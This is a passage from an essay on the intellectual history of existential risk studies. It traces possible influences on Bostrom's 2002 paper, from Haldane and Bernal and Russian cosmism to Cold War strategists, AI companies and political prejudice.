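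Bernal's plans raise the same difficulty. He worried that enhanced people might dominate or exterminate everyone else, and proposed that the enhanced people move to hollowed-out asteroids. The Earth might then become "a human zoo", managed so well that the people in it never noticed. Bernal was trying to prevent a genocide, but many people would also consider the zoo a disaster.

There is much less evidence that the two men influenced Bostrom. Bell and Taillandier say that they had a huge influence on later futurists, and quote the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who called Bernal's 1929 book "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made". Their ideas could have reached Bostrom through fiction, but he cites neither man in his 2002 paper. The historians also say he departed from the pair's socialism, since he had no plans to replace capitalism.

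Haldane and Bernal also had opponents who worried about the future of the species. Bertrand Russell, a prominent critic of their faith in science, later organised the 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons. If the interwar debate did influence existential risk research, the influence came from both sides.

### Russian cosmism

The Russian cosmists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries hoped science would conquer death and take humanity into space. Nikolai Fedorov, the best known of them, thought people had a duty to bring their dead ancestors back to life. These ideas clearly resemble transhumanism, and the "C" in TESCREAL stands for cosmism.

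That letter, however, refers to a modern version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, too late to have shaped the 2001 paper. Goertzel isn't a follower of Bostrom's either. Bell and Taillandier cite his complaint that Bostrom's plans amount to "AI vanguardism", or rule by an enlightened few.

The older cosmists could have been a source, but Bostrom cites none of them in 2002, even on the two topics where citing them would have been natural. He cites Hanson and Freitas on the settlement of space, and Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) on the hope of reviving the dead. Ettinger was an American who wanted to freeze bodies until doctors could repair them.

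One reference list can't rule out an indirect link. Haldane and Bernal, for example, admired Soviet science and might have picked up cosmist ideas along with it. To establish the link, a historian would need an early text on existential risk that names Fedorov or one of his followers, or a letter showing that an early writer on the subject had read them. The historian would also have to show what they contributed, since Fedorov wanted to undo past deaths, while Bostrom wanted to stop humanity from losing its future.

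### Cold War strategy

Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the United States Air Force. The sociologist Steve Fuller has proposed him as a model for thinking about the end of civilisation. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller calls the Cold War "the gold standard for this line of thought".

Kahn asked what to do after a nuclear war that had killed perhaps a quarter or half of the world's population. In another IEET essay, Fuller explains that the question is appealing because planners must work out which technologies the survivors would need, and those technologies may be useful even if the war never comes. He also thinks governments will find it easier to prepare for recovery than to agree on disarmament.

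Fuller recommends Kahn as an alternative to Bostrom, but doesn't claim that Bostrom learned from Kahn. The two also worked on different problems. Kahn planned for disasters that humanity could recover from, which Bostrom doesn't count as existential. A war that killed half of humanity, for example, would be endurable in Bostrom's sense if the rest could rebuild. Fuller thinks there are almost no existential risks. In his view, people lack the power to make a weapon that would kill everyone, and they are strong enough to recover from their mistakes.

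He supports this with the outcome of the Cold War, in which none of the worst cases happened. But a war that never took place can't show how well people would have recovered from it. Also, if the Cold War had ended in extinction, nobody would be here to count it as a failure, a problem Bostrom had studied for his doctorate. In a note, Bostrom repeats a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If that estimate was about right, the Cold War ended peacefully partly because of luck.

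Kahn came closer to Bostrom's subject in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), where he discussed a hypothetical "Doomsday Machine" that would automatically destroy all human life. Stanley Kubrick put such a machine in his satirical film *Dr. Strangelove* and used Kahn as a model for the title character. In the founding paper, Bostrom cites the film as a rare example of fiction without a happy ending, but he doesn't cite Kahn.

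The paper's citations show how another strategist, Thomas Schelling, influenced it. Schelling had asked how a country can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war when doing so would be suicidal. One answer is to threaten something less certain, such as a confrontation that might get out of control. A government can then gain by making its own weapons or command system a little unsafe. Bostrom applies this idea to nanotechnology. Engineers could in principle make a catastrophic accident extremely unlikely, but an army might prefer to leave some of the danger.

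He cites Schelling again on why countries might fail to agree on a treaty, and cites Schelling's 2000 paper on how much weight to give to benefits in the distant future. He also borrows the strategists' distinction between an unstable arms race, in which each side does best to keep building weapons whatever the other does, and an unstable crisis, in which each side does best to strike first. Following Gubrud, he warns that nanotechnology could produce both.

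Amadae (2018) reports in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* that, according to recent historians, military concerns drove the development of game theory and other methods of making decisions. Bostrom's arguments about bargaining belong to that tradition. Some of its mathematics is older, though. In 1928, John von Neumann proved the theorem behind maximin, the rule Bostrom rejects.

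Strategists gave Bostrom a way to analyse conflicts, but none of this makes existential risk a hawkish idea. He used their approach to argue for an international security system, and atomic scientists had called for something similar in the 1946 essay collection *One World or None*. His readiness to attack countries that refuse to join also has a precedent outside RAND. In the late 1940s Russell, better known as a peace campaigner, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Bostrom doesn't cite him, and may have reached the same position because he faced the same problem.

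### AI companies

*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, made the most recent of these claims in *Prospect* magazine in October 2026. Its standfirst calls the danger of AI wiping out humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball was responding to public alarm that began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and a previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

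Ball argues that the companies have taught the public to see their engineers as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists then ask the engineers how dangerous AI is and seldom ask how they know. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The article is mainly about who has the authority to speak, and the example illustrates that issue well.

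It fails as an account of where the idea came from, because the idea is older than OpenAI, which dates from 2015, and Anthropic, which dates from 2021. Ball himself says the warnings are nothing new, and he cites Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence and a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. Bostrom had badly programmed superintelligence on his list by 2002, and in 1863 Samuel Butler wrote about a catastrophe caused by machines.

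People from the technology industry did play a part in the early history. Bill Joy, for example, was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when he published his warning in *WIRED*. But he called for limits on research, which suggests he wasn't trying to promote the industry.

A stronger argument for a commercial connection rests on Bostrom's assumptions. Ball objects to a "capitalistic story" in which technical progress is as inevitable as a law of nature. Bostrom thought that nobody can permanently ban a profitable technology and that superintelligence should come early, and both views fit that story. A company could quote them to defend its own work, but it would have to leave out his view that governments should slow down dangerous technologies.

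The companies' later use of the idea is a separate matter. A warning that a product might end the world implies that the product is very powerful, so it could impress investors, but it could also frighten customers and bring in regulators. Showing that the companies spread the warning for profit would require evidence of their intentions, such as internal plans or a comparison of what they told investors and governments. Coxon resigned in protest, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, so neither was obviously serving an employer's interests. Ball could answer that people can sincerely believe a story they learned at work.

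According to Bell and Taillandier, philanthropists who drew on Bostrom's work helped to bring more than $300 million into AI safety after 2015. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) writes that speculation about AI drives the industry's practices and also contributes to academic studies of existential hazards. Such a common cause would explain why companies and academics sound alike without either having invented the other's concerns.

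Not everyone in the field accepts the warnings about AI either. Milan Ćirković, Bostrom's former co-editor, calls existential risk studies indispensable, but in *The penalty of Adams* (2026) he dismisses the claim that advanced AI will exterminate us as "unsupported nonsense". He thinks new forms of life usually leave room for older ones, as mammals did for birds.

### Parties and prejudice

Nothing in the 2002 paper ties it to a political party or an extremist group. The most radical organisation Bostrom cites is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop having children. He cites it as an example of a danger he thinks very unlikely.

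Beard and Torres do describe two of the field's forerunners in environmental writing, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, as "dripping with racial prejudice" and concerned with the survival of "The West". Both books are about the collapse of civilisation, and both writers were alarmed by population growth. Bostrom cites neither book. He lists the exhaustion of natural resources among his crunches, but he doesn't include overpopulation on any of his lists.

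Critics of existential risk studies have also been accused of political bias. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the journalist Adam Becker attacks the field along with Silicon Valley's plans for space and AI. Ćirković, whose review covers the book among other things, calls it "strongly ideologically charged" and traces its position to left-wing academics in the West. He argues that humanity must manage existential risks to have any future, whatever kind of future people want. This is a good reason for people of all parties to care about extinction, but it is less persuasive about lost potential, because they may disagree over what would count as a loss.

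Bostrom's viewpoint in 2002 showed some national bias, rather than a partisan one. He writes that some technologies help attackers and defenders equally, and that it is good for "countries we identify as responsible" to develop them, because they "increase our technological superiority over our potential enemies". Bostrom, a Swede then teaching at an American university, doesn't specify which countries "our" refers to.
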